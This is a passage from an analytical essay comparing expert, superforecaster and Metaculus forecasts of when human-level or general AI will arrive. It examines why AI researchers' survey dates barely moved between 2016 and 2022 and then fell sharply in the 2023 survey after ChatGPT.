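| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2050 (early 2020) | 2028 (31 October) | 22 years earlier | about 80% shorter |
| Metaculus, general AI | mid-2057 (about spring 2022) | 2040 (31 October) | 17 years earlier | about 50% shorter |
| Cotra, transformative AI | about 2050 (2020) | 2040 | 10 years earlier | about 40% shorter |
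| Kokotajlo, varying definitions | about 2050 (early 2020) | 2029 (early in the year) | 21 years earlier | about 75% shorter |
| Surveyed researchers, HLMI | 2061 (2016) | 2060 (summer) | 1 year earlier | about 16% shorter |

### Forecasters who stayed cautious

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that overlapped with the 2022 survey, for which AI Impacts collected answers between June and August. The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The other 89 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or catastrophic risk in general.

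Participants put much more work into their forecasts than survey respondents usually do. They discussed the forecasts in teams over four months and wrote out their reasons, and the organisers offered prizes for good explanations. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2060, the Institute used a method called reciprocal scoring to reward accuracy on the long-run questions.

One question asked for the date of "advanced AI", a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the Institute also asked participants about AGI directly, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound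 transformation. These are the median answers that Hadshar reports:

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date for advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 (later questionnaire) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

The superforecasters' date for advanced AI, 2060, matches the surveyed researchers' date for HLMI, but advanced AI is in most respects a far easier target because it involves no physical work and doesn't have to be cheaper than people. The superforecasters were therefore more cautious than the machine learning researchers. The tournament's AI experts were also more cautious, at least when the Institute asked about human labor. They gave a 20% chance by 2070, while the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060.

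That last comparison depends on which survey question one uses. Full substitution for human labor sounds more like full automation of labor (FAOL) than HLMI, and respondents to the 2022 survey gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2164. A gamma curve through those two points gives about 18% by 2070, almost the same as the AI experts' 20%. The agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that two groups of AI experts answer similarly when a question makes them think about replacing workers.

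Superforecasters were inconsistent too. About 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070. Skill at short-range forecasting doesn't seem to keep wording from affecting people's answers.

Only a few AI experts answered the tournament's own AGI questions: nine gave a date for advanced AI and five gave probabilities for Bostrom's statement, while 23 answered the later questionnaire. Over months of discussion, the spread of AI experts' median dates for advanced AI grew by 35%, while the spread among superforecasters shrank by 38%. So the 2046 date is weak evidence of what AI experts in general expected. The superforecasters' dates are better evidence, because more than 30 people answered each time, and they show that caution in the summer of 2022 was not limited to people who publish machine learning research.

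### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions have since been settled. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, four results on AI show how much probability each group had given to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
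| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the superforecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

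Four results are a small sample, especially since they all depend on related advances in language models. The AI experts did better in an earlier check. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores with the results for June 2023. He found that the tournament's AI experts had done reasonably well, while the superforecasters had again underestimated progress. A year before, he had found that the actual scores were far out in the upper tail of the predictions he had commissioned from the forecasting company Hypermind.

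The Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions, and that participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Those estimates concerned catastrophes, not AGI dates, but the result is a reason not to conclude from a missed benchmark that the superforecasters' 2060 forecast was also too late.

The tournament took place only once, so it can't show whether the superforecasters had changed their minds since 2020. Its AGI dates also can't show who reacted to GPT-3.

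### Whether the changes are comparable

Differences in definition matter less when comparing how far forecasts moved than when comparing the dates themselves, provided each forecaster keeps the same definition, but Cotra changed hers. She listed her reasons for moving her forecast to 2040 roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most of the work of machine learning research would be enough, because that would speed up everything else.

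She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. Neither change was a response to what AI systems had done since GPT-3. Results on some benchmarks had come faster than forecasters predicted, and this did influence her, though she was unsure how much weight to give it. The continued success of larger models moved her only modestly because her report had already given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the report, credits her with getting that right.

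Cotra didn't say how much each reason contributed to the ten-year shift. If the lower bar and the corrected cost explain half of it, about five years remain. Similarly, the surveyed researchers' date was four or five years earlier than the no-news baseline, but that shift took six years, while Cotra's took two.

Metaculus's weakly general AI question uses specific tests, and a system that passed all of them might still be unable to do most jobs. 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, also warns about the definition behind the Metaculus dates. The question therefore resembles the survey's task milestones more than HLMI, and the surveyed researchers moved their forecasts by a decade or more on several of those milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. So the 22-year fall on this weaker question is poor evidence that Metaculus users and the researchers reacted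 differently to the same news.

The general AI question is a better match for HLMI because it covers physical as well as mental skills. It is also stricter in one way, because it requires a single system. Its forecast date moved 17 years earlier during 2022. An easier standard doesn't explain that shift, but a change in who was forecasting might explain part of it.

### Who was forecasting, and since when

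Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and a commenter in *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* points out that most of them are not experts in the field. The group also changes over time. The Decoder reports that the number of people forecasting weakly general AI grew from about 20 to 747 by 2023. As the predicted date moved earlier in the spring of 2022, the number of forecasters on what seems to be the same question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. If all 70 newcomers gave dates earlier than the existing median, a simple median would move to the date at the 38th percentile of the original forecasters. Because opinions were spread over decades, that date could be several years earlier even if none of the original forecasters had changed their minds.

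Most of the 2022 survey's respondents were also new, but AI Impacts had invited published authors whether or not they cared about timelines, while someone who joins a forecasting site in the month of an exciting AI release probably does care. Cotra saw a related pressure on herself. She wrote that most of her social circle already believed in short timelines, and that people had constantly told her hers were too long and hardly ever too short.

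The groups also don't form their views independently. As of March 2023, the text of Metaculus's question on weakly general AI referred users to expert surveys, including one in which half of AI researchers gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 (Metaculus, 2023).

The other forecasts also start later, in 2020 or after, while the survey comparison starts in 2016, and what researchers thought in early 2020 is uncertain. The 2019 panel's date was 2076. If that reflected researchers' views in general, the 2022 survey's date of 2060 would be a move of 16 years in under three years, as large as most of the other forecasters' moves. The main 2019 sample gave 2060 for an easier target, so researchers' forecasts for the harder one may also have moved afterwards, by an unknown amount. The panel's date is too uncertain to show that such a move happened, but the evidence doesn't rule it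 out.

There is firmer evidence of a divergence in the 10% dates, the years by which each forecast puts the chance of arrival at 10%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists the 10% date in Cotra's 2022 forecast as 2026, about six years earlier than in Cotra's 2020 forecast. The surveyed researchers' 10% date moved later, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2029 in the 2022 survey. Still, the two 2022 forecasts were close on the chance of arrival by 2030. Epoch AI lists 15% for Cotra and 12% for the survey, compared with 29% for Metaculus.

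Metaculus users probably still moved more than the researchers after these corrections. On Metaculus's general AI question the difference may be around ten years, since the date there fell by 17 years and the researchers' date was four or five years earlier than the no-news baseline. Changes in who took part on either side could make the difference considerably smaller. Without the lower bar and the corrected cost, Cotra's move may not differ much from the researchers'. Kokotajlo is only one person, and his definition changed along the way. The evidence is weakest for the idea that everyone except machine learning researchers took GPT-3 as a sign that AGI was near, because Metaculus users had moved most of the way back to their old date by October 2021 and the superforecasters were still at 2060 a year later.

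## Explanations for the lack of movement

The survey papers report that the forecast date for HLMI barely changed, but they don't explain why. Five explanations fit at least some of the data, and several could be true at once. All five are inferences, although the researchers who ran the surveys have argued for parts of them.

Measured against the no-news baseline, the forecast moved four or five years earlier between 2016 and 2022, which is more than the headline dates moved. An explanation only has to account for why it didn't move by ten years or more, as some other forecasters' dates did.

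The gamma curve through the two published points of the 2016 forecast rises by about 0.9 percentage points a year around 2061, when it reaches 50%. For the 50% date to come ten years closer, the average probability that respondents gave for a year in the middle of the century would have had to rise by nine or ten points. This gives a rough measure for judging the possible explanations.

### Researchers already expected fast progress

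A forecast should move when events differ from what the forecaster expected. Someone who in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 presumably expected AI to keep improving for decades. If progress over the next six years roughly matched that expectation, the forecaster had no reason to change the date.

The 2016 respondents already expected a lot of progress. Grace and colleagues (2018) report that respondents expected machines to manage 20 of the survey's 32 tasks within ten years. Several of those tasks resemble what language models went on to do. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat an expert at answering easily searched factual questions within about 7 years, write simple Python programs within about 8, and write good high-school history essays within about 10.

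OpenAI published GPT-3 four years after that survey. GPT-3 could attempt all three tasks, but not reliably to the standard the survey described. Even full success would not have been very surprising, because a 50% chance within 9.6 years (the exact figure for the essay) implies a 25% chance within four years if the chance is the same every year. Machines had reached two of the milestones on the whole list by the start of 2022, while the 2016 forecasts implied about four, so overall progress was not ahead of the forecasts either.

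Grace and colleagues made a similar argument before the 2022 survey. They argued that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and that AI experts could use similar regularities in their predictions. They meant this as a reason to think experts might forecast well, but if the argument is right, it is also a reason for good forecasts to stay the same.

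However, the list of tasks may not capture what was new about GPT-3. Respondents forecast a date for each task separately and could picture a different system for each. GPT-3 was a single model that attempted question answering, translation, essays and code without special training for any of them. A researcher who had correctly forecast when AI would do each task could still have been surprised that one model attempted them all.

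Some results clearly surprised researchers. By 2019 they had brought forward their forecast of when AI would write a bestselling novel by more than a decade, which they wouldn't have done if language technology had only progressed as they expected. Most respondents in 2022 had given no forecast in 2016, so the explanation has to lie in the field's general outlook, which newcomers would have picked up from their colleagues.

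If AI had progressed as researchers expected, they should also have become more confident in their forecasts, because several years of expected progress make both very early and very late dates less likely. Zhang and colleagues compared confidence in the milestone forecasts from 2016 and 2019 and found no significant difference. They warn that their stricter standard, which required someone to achieve the milestone publicly, could have added uncertainty and hidden a real increase in confidence.

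If this explanation is right, the predicted date for HLMI should stay about the same as long as AI becomes able to do tasks roughly when researchers expected, and move earlier only when results clearly beat the forecasts.

### "Every task" is a demanding target

HLMI arrives only when machines can do even the hardest task, so fast progress on other tasks may make little difference to its date. GPT-3's success at writing, for example, was at best indirect evidence about when a machine would be able to repair a roof.

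A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that language work and physical work are the only two obstacles, and that progress on one has no bearing on the other. Then:

P(HLMI by 2061) = P(language work by 2061) × P(physical work by 2061)

Someone might think machines have a 90% chance of mastering language by 2061 and a 55% chance of mastering physical work, which together give about a 50% chance of HLMI. If this person becomes certain about language after seeing GPT-3, their probability of HLMI rises only to 55%. At 0.9 percentage points a year, that increase moves the date about six years earlier, which is not far from the four or five years by which the survey's date preceded the baseline.

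This explanation fits two findings. Forecasts for writing a novel moved while the HLMI date did not, and in 2019 the dates people gave for milestones were not linked to the dates they gave for HLMI. It also fits the pattern among outside forecasters, since the Metaculus date that fell furthest was for a question with a short list of specific tests.

Progress in language could still have mattered a lot to anyone who thought AI would soon speed up its own development. Ajeya Cotra lowered the bar for transformative AI partly for this reason. AI Impacts asked about a version of this idea, the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI systems did nearly all research and development. In 2022, 33% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct (up from 29% in 2016), 21% gave it about an even chance, and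 46% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. So in both years most researchers lacked a strong reason to think that progress on one kind of work would quickly lead to progress on all the others.

The trouble is with physical work as the obstacle. The 2016 respondents didn't regard it as the hardest part:

| Task | Wait for a 50% chance, 2016 survey |
|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well as a shop employee | 5.6 years |
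| Assembling any LEGO set | 8.4 years |
| Beating the best runners over 5 km on two legs | 11.8 years |
| Writing a bestselling novel | 33.0 years |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 33.8 years |
| Proving publishable theorems | 43.4 years |

The researchers expected machines to do each of the three physical tasks at least twenty years before any of the three intellectual ones, and to replace surgeons well before AI researchers. The jobs that respondents named in 2023 as likely to be among the last to become automatable fit this pattern. The five most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Surgeons and nurses work with their hands, but building, repair, farming and cleaning were not among the five.

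The explanation is therefore more plausible if researchers saw research as the last obstacle. GPT-3 was a long way from doing original science, so a researcher who considered science the hardest task could be impressed by the model without changing their HLMI forecast. But by 2022, forecasts for theorem-proving, about the closest of the survey's original tasks to original research, had also moved earlier, and the HLMI date still barely changed.

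The main sample in 2019 gave a date of 2060 for an easier target, which is also weak evidence against this explanation. If a few hard tasks had been making the forecasts later, a target that left them out should have produced an earlier date.

If this explanation is correct, better language models alone should hardly change the forecast date. Capable general-purpose robots or systems that do original research should change it, depending on which kind of task researchers had expected to be automated last.

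### Researchers doubted that scale was enough

GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger. How much researchers learned from it about HLMI depended on what they thought AI still lacked. Those who believed that larger versions of existing methods would eventually do everything would have seen GPT-3 as a sign that this approach could work and that the remaining wait depended mostly on computers and money. Researchers who thought AI still needed several new ideas would have learned less, because a larger model didn't supply them.

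AI Impacts did not ask its respondents which of these they believed, but Michael, Holtzman and colleagues put a similar question to researchers in natural language processing (NLP). *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the results of their survey, which ran from May to June 2022 and overlapped with the start of the AI Impacts survey. They sought the views of active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. About 6,323 people met this definition. The survey was completed by 480 people, including 327 active researchers, or about 5% of those who qualified.

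Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, with no neutral option, and then guessed what share of the group would agree. One statement was that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, while the average guess was 47%. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement.

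Other answers also suggest doubts about scale. More than 72% thought that the field focused too much on it. About half (51%) thought that some important problems would require experts to build in strong assumptions, which is nearly the opposite of letting a large model learn everything from data. And 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would be clearly inspired by work in linguistics or cognitive science from recent decades. Michael and colleagues found that last result especially surprising, because even the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem to fit that description.

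Yet 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI, a term the survey left them to define. Even if everyone who thought scaling was sufficient also agreed with this, at least about 40% of the sample must have considered the models a significant step and still thought that scaling wouldn't be enough. This is consistent with an HLMI forecast that moves only a little. Progress brings the forecast date closer only if it exceeds what people already expected, and people who think further ideas are necessary can't easily say how long those will take.

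Michael and colleagues did not ask for dates, so applying these answers to HLMI dates is an inference. The answers do suggest that popular discussion of scaling may not have reflected the views of the NLP community. Researchers themselves thought belief in scaling was nearly three times as common as it was. Anyone outside the field who judged its opinion from public debate could easily have made the same mistake and wrongly expected the AI Impacts date to move earlier.

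#### How far the NLP answers carry over

Michael and colleagues advertised their survey partly on Twitter, and 37% of respondents said they had heard of it there. About 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, while 8% were in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. The imbalance could matter because opinions about language models varied by region. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. The published comparisons don't show whether researchers in Asia had more faith in scaling.

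The statement's wording may also make the 17% figure exaggerate researchers' scepticism. Researchers should have disagreed with the statement even if they expected scaled-up models to solve nine in ten important problems, or thought scaling would work with a few improvements to the method. NLP researchers answered only once, so their answers can't show whether doubts about scale had grown or shrunk since 2016.

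Academics made up 73% of this sample, and few academics have the computers to train the largest models. Some may have hoped that scale would not be enough, since otherwise companies would do most of the important work, and this hope may have biased their answers. But any such bias would also have affected the AI Impacts surveys, whose 2016 respondents were 82% academic.

#### The same doubts and the value of hardware

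The AI Impacts answers about the causes of progress seem to conflict with doubts about scale. In 2022, the organisers asked how much less progress AI would have made if various inputs had been smaller. These were the median answers:

| Imagined change | Less progress in AI |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 50% |
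| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much effort by researchers | 25% |

In the first change, hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20, or about 2.3 halvings instead of 4.3. If AI progress were proportional to the number of halvings, it would have been 46% smaller. The median answer was a larger reduction, which implies that cheaper hardware mattered even more than proportionality would suggest.

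The table doesn't show that hardware matters most, because its rows describe changes of different sizes. In the hardware scenario, hardware ends up four times as expensive as it really was, while the funding scenario only halves the budget. If each halving of funding removes 35% of progress, two halvings leave 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. That is 58% less progress, almost the same as the answer for hardware.

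The percentages also add up to far more than 100%. Respondents seem to have thought that AI needed all these inputs together, and that a shortage of any one would have held back the rest. Somebody who holds that view can say that cheap hardware was essential and that hardware with the methods of 2022 won't be enough. The two surveys are therefore compatible, though the hardware answers do rule out the idea that machine learning researchers dismissed computing power as unimportant. (In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues saw more answers of 0% and 100% to these questions than they had expected, which made them suspect that some people had misunderstood.)

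The share of respondents who saw progress accelerating in their own area fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022, which also fits these doubts. Researchers who believed that scaling would lead directly to HLMI would probably have reported acceleration, so the fall suggests that this belief was not spreading quickly through the field. However, many respondents worked in areas where large language models had made little difference by 2022.

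If doubts about scaling kept the forecast date from moving, it should move when larger models do things that researchers thought would require new ideas. Soon after 2020, researchers who believed in scaling should also have moved their forecasts to earlier dates, while doubters left theirs unchanged for longer. A survey could check this by asking the same people whether they agree with the scaling statement and when they expect HLMI.

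### Few had thought hard about the question

Researchers can publish papers on machine learning without working out when machines will outperform people at everything. Some respondents may never have considered the question before the survey, which took about 12 minutes in 2016 and a median of 16 minutes in 2023. They could still give an answer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

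In the same survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would exist. Grace and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that AI enthusiasts and worriers did not dominate the sample, but it also suggests that most respondents lacked a worked-out view.

"A great deal" was the highest of five options, however, and the full range of answers from 2016 looks less careless:

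| Thought given to when HLMI will exist | Share of respondents, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Very little | 6% |
| A little | 27% |
| A moderate amount | 28% |
| A lot | 31% |
| A great deal | 8% |

Thirty-nine percent of respondents had thought about the question a lot or a great deal, and only a third had thought about it a little or less.

#### How quick answers could hold a date still

The simplest possibility is that people give a stock answer. Someone who thinks HLMI is a long way off, but not impossibly far, might say 40 years whenever they are asked. The median answer in 2016 was 40 years among people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing.

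If everyone had answered this way, the forecast date would have moved to 2067 by 2022. It didn't, so stock answers can't fully explain the lack of movement, but they could have offset a real change in the forecasts of people who had followed the evidence.

Suppose that the 61% of respondents who had given the question at most moderate thought always expected HLMI to be the same number of years away. On the gamma curve for 2016, the chance of HLMI within 39 years is about 45%, so in 2022 this group would have given it a 45% chance by 2061. For the average across all respondents to stay at 50% for that year, the other 39% would have to give about 58%. On a curve of the same shape, their 50% date would be about 2054. The group that had thought more about the question could therefore have moved its date seven years earlier while the combined date stayed at 2061.

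Another possibility is that quick answers are mostly noise, with one person saying 20 years and another 200 without much reason for either. The average of several hundred such guesses can be stable because a new sample contains about the same mixture of low and high ones. New evidence would then change the answers of only the few people who connect it with the question. If only the 8% in the top category had raised their probability of HLMI by 2061 from 50% to 80%, the average would have risen by 2.4 points, and the forecast date would have moved less than three years.

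A third possible explanation is that respondents remembered reading that experts expected human-level AI around 2060 and repeated that date. This would keep the predicted date constant, rather than the number of years until it. It is plausible because the 2016 results received a good deal of press coverage, but it wouldn't directly explain the answers of the half of the sample who had to give probabilities for set numbers of years.

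#### What the other answers show

The best evidence for this explanation is the large effect of wording. When the survey asked for years instead of probabilities, respondents' forecasts implied half as long a wait for HLMI, which shouldn't happen if people have settled views. Respondents' dates for milestones also weren't linked to their dates for HLMI, which suggests that many didn't base one forecast on the other.

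Answers about AI safety did change a great deal between 2016 and 2022, which may count against the explanation that respondents paid no attention to the subject and gave stock answers. But judging whether safety research deserves more support takes less thought than forecasting a date, and the news could have changed respondents' views on safety without prompting them to revisit their forecasts.

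The 7.6% figure is almost identical to the 8% of 2016, yet the forecast date moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. A shortage of careful thought may make forecasts slow to respond, but it evidently doesn't prevent them from changing. Unreflective answers could even be easier to change than considered ones if the subject gets prominent news coverage.

Grace and colleagues found that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little or very little. They caution that worry may lead people to think about the subject, as well as the other way round. Their paper doesn't make the same comparison for HLMI dates, but they have published the anonymised answers, so others could make it.

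Comparing respondents who had thought hard about high-level machine intelligence with those who had not would be a good test of whether quick answers kept the forecast from moving. If they did, the first group should be less affected by how the question was worded, and their dates should have moved earlier between 2016 and 2022 while everyone else's moved later.

### The respondents changed

The surveys didn't follow a fixed group of people, so a change in who answered could have kept the combined date from moving. This would require the newer respondents to have given later dates than the earlier ones would have given in 2022.

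Turnover was certainly large enough to matter. The 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted in 2022 came from a random half of the 2021 authors, which implies roughly 8,500 in all, compared with 1,634 in 2016. Even if every author from 2015 had published at the same conferences in 2021, they would have made up only about 19% of the total. (These are counts of people the organisers could reach by email, so they measure the field's growth only roughly.)

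#### Newcomers and region

Being new to the field doesn't seem to affect when researchers expect HLMI. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted their forecasts in 2016, and Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or citations in 2023. Newcomers could therefore change the combined forecast mainly if they differed from earlier respondents in some other way.

The clearest such difference is in where people studied. In the 2016 survey, respondents who studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who studied in North America expected it in 74. The medians for the two countries with the most respondents were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. In a regression by Grace and colleagues that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the framing of the question, people educated in North America expected to wait nearly three times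 as long as people educated in Asia (e^1.05 ≈ 2.9).

Later surveys found a difference in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2019, researchers educated in Asia gave timelines "49% shorter" than those educated in North America. As with the framing effect, this figure seems to come from reading a log coefficient as a percentage. The coefficients of −0.47 and −0.50 mean waits about 38% or 39% shorter, and the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia put HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents as a group. None of the surveys explains the gap.

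People educated in Asia made up about 33% of the 2016 respondents whose region was known, and about 39% of those in 2023. If each regional group's forecasts have the same general shape as the combined 2016 curve, people educated in Asia give HLMI about a 67% chance of arriving within 45 years, and people educated in North America give it about 32%. A shift of six percentage points in the sample from people educated in North America to people educated in Asia would therefore raise the average chance by about two percentage points and bring the forecast date two or three years closer.

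A change in the regional mix of respondents would have pushed the date earlier, so it can't explain why the date barely moved. If the mix had already changed by 2022, that would account for the whole one-year move and perhaps a little more. But the 2023 survey covered more venues, so the regional mix in 2022 may have been closer to 2016's.

#### People who didn't reply

Response bias affects a trend only if the bias changes between surveys or if non-respondents' views change differently from respondents' views. In 2016, respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents (2,741 against 4,528) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). In 2023, authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list. Senior researchers were underrepresented both times, but this shouldn't have changed either result much, because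 seniority and citations don't predict when respondents expect HLMI.

In the 2023 survey, people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average. Researchers educated in Asia expect HLMI sooner, so this lower response rate probably made the published date slightly too late. People educated in Asia were also underrepresented in the 2016 sample, making up 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents, though that difference could be due to chance.

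The effect of missing replies from industry researchers is harder to judge. These researchers were much less likely to reply in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found no significant link between working in industry and answers about HLMI. That result covers industry as a whole, though, and only a few companies train the largest models. If researchers at those companies expected HLMI much sooner and had become harder to reach by 2022, their absence would have made the 2022 forecast later than it otherwise would have been.

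The effect would probably be small. Suppose such people would have made up 5% of the sample and rated HLMI 30 percentage points more likely than other respondents did. Leaving them out would lower the average probability by 1.5 points and make the forecast date less than two years later.

| Change between 2016 and 2022 | Push on the 50% date | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| More newcomers to the field | None detected | – |
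| More respondents educated in Asia, if the change had happened by 2022 | Earlier | Up to two or three years |
| Fewer replies from highly cited researchers | None detected | – |
| Fewer replies from researchers at leading AI companies | Later, if they expect HLMI sooner | Under two years |
| More replies from people worried about AI | Earlier, if they expect HLMI sooner | Unknown |

The measured changes in who answered the surveys therefore either had no detectable effect on the forecast date or made it earlier. For a change in respondents to hide a large shift toward earlier dates, newcomers would have to be more sceptical than experienced researchers in a way that region, seniority, citations and employer don't capture. People drawn to machine learning by its practical uses might be more sceptical in this way, but the surveys contain no evidence that they are.

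If new respondents masked a shift toward earlier forecasts, people who answered more than once should have moved their dates earlier. The 2019 panel moved theirs later, though this result is highly uncertain and predates GPT-3.

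## What the fall after ChatGPT shows

AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in October 2023, fourteen months after its 2022 survey closed and less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

The forecast date for human-level AI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. Whatever kept the forecast stable until 2022 had either stopped working by October 2023 or was too weak to offset the effect of events in between.

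### How large the fall was

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues, instead of two. Invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses and drew 2,778 responses, including 1,714 forecasts of HLMI. Grace and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the fall by running Yuen's test on the answers from people given the fixed-probabilities framing. The test compares two averages after dropping the most extreme answers at both ends, and it gave p = .0001. If researchers' views had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would turn up about once in ten thousand surveys.

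The new venues don't explain the fall, because their authors' 50% date was within about three months of the date from NeurIPS and ICML authors. The mix of framings doesn't explain it either, because the wait was 12 years shorter than in 2022 both for people giving probabilities (34 years) and for people giving years (17 years).

The fall looks just as large in terms of probability. The 2023 forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and a curve with the same chance of arrival every year passes close to both points. On that curve, the probability that HLMI has *not* arrived halves every 24 years. The year 2060 was 37 years away, so the chance of HLMI by then was:

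1 − 2^(−37/24) ≈ 66%

In 2022 the figure for 2060 was 50%, so the average rose by about 16 percentage points. A few enthusiasts couldn't have caused that rise. If it had come entirely from respondents moving from 50% to complete certainty, about a third of the sample would have had to do so.

Researchers still disagreed widely about the date. Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations and suggests summarising them as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. His 20% date is almost the same as the published 50% date for HLMI because the forecasts for occupations are much later than those for tasks.

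### The narrower forecasts moved less

The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 task milestones. Grace and colleagues report that 21 of the forecast dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average of 1.0 years earlier. (They give a standard error of 0.18 years. The usual formula, with their standard deviation of 2.0 and 32 tasks, gives 0.35. The average is clearly different from zero either way.)

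Comparing HLMI's thirteen-year shift with the average task's one-year shift exaggerates the contrast, because most of the tasks were already expected much sooner than HLMI. The expected wait for HLMI shrank by about 35%. If the wait for a task that was ten years away in 2022 had shrunk by the same proportion, its date would have moved a little over two years earlier. The average task's date moved about half that much.

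The forecasts for individual tasks also moved unevenly. In Grace and colleagues' chart, which sorts tasks by the size of the change, the forecast for writing a bestselling novel moved furthest among the nearer milestones. The Putnam competition and simple Python programs are close behind, while StarCraft, LEGO and laundry are at the opposite end.

Some other answers barely changed. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. The share who thought it likely or quite likely that AI doing nearly all research would lead to explosive technological progress was 29%, compared with 33% the year before. Only 299 people answered that question in 2023, so the small drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a rise.

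### What the fall implies for each explanation

The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same definition of HLMI and combined answers in the same way, but the forecast date still moved, so neither can have been enough by itself to keep the forecast from changing. They may have made the forecast less sensitive to news, but that is a weaker claim and harder to test.

The fall is hardest to reconcile with the idea that "every task" was too demanding a target for language models to affect. In the earlier example of a researcher with only two obstacles in mind, complete success in language raised the chance of HLMI from 50% to 55%, well short of 66%. Sudden optimism about robots doesn't explain the difference, because forecasts for assembling LEGO and folding laundry were among those that moved earlier by the least, if at all. Respondents must either have treated progress in language as evidence about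 other kinds of work or not have been reasoning task by task.

If researchers had expected the progress they saw up to 2022, their forecast date for HLMI should have moved earlier once results beat their expectations, and it did. But the average task date moved only one year earlier, which suggests a moderate surprise, and on this explanation a moderate surprise shouldn't bring HLMI forward by thirteen years. Perhaps the survey's tasks, which AI Impacts mostly wrote in 2016, missed what impressed people about the new models, such as the range of things a single system could do.

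Doubts about scaling could have worked in much the same way. A researcher who thought larger models would never reason well, and then saw GPT-4 solve problems that earlier models couldn't, had good reason to forecast an earlier date. But AI Impacts didn't ask about scaling in either year, so we can't tell from the answers whether it was the doubters who changed their forecasts.

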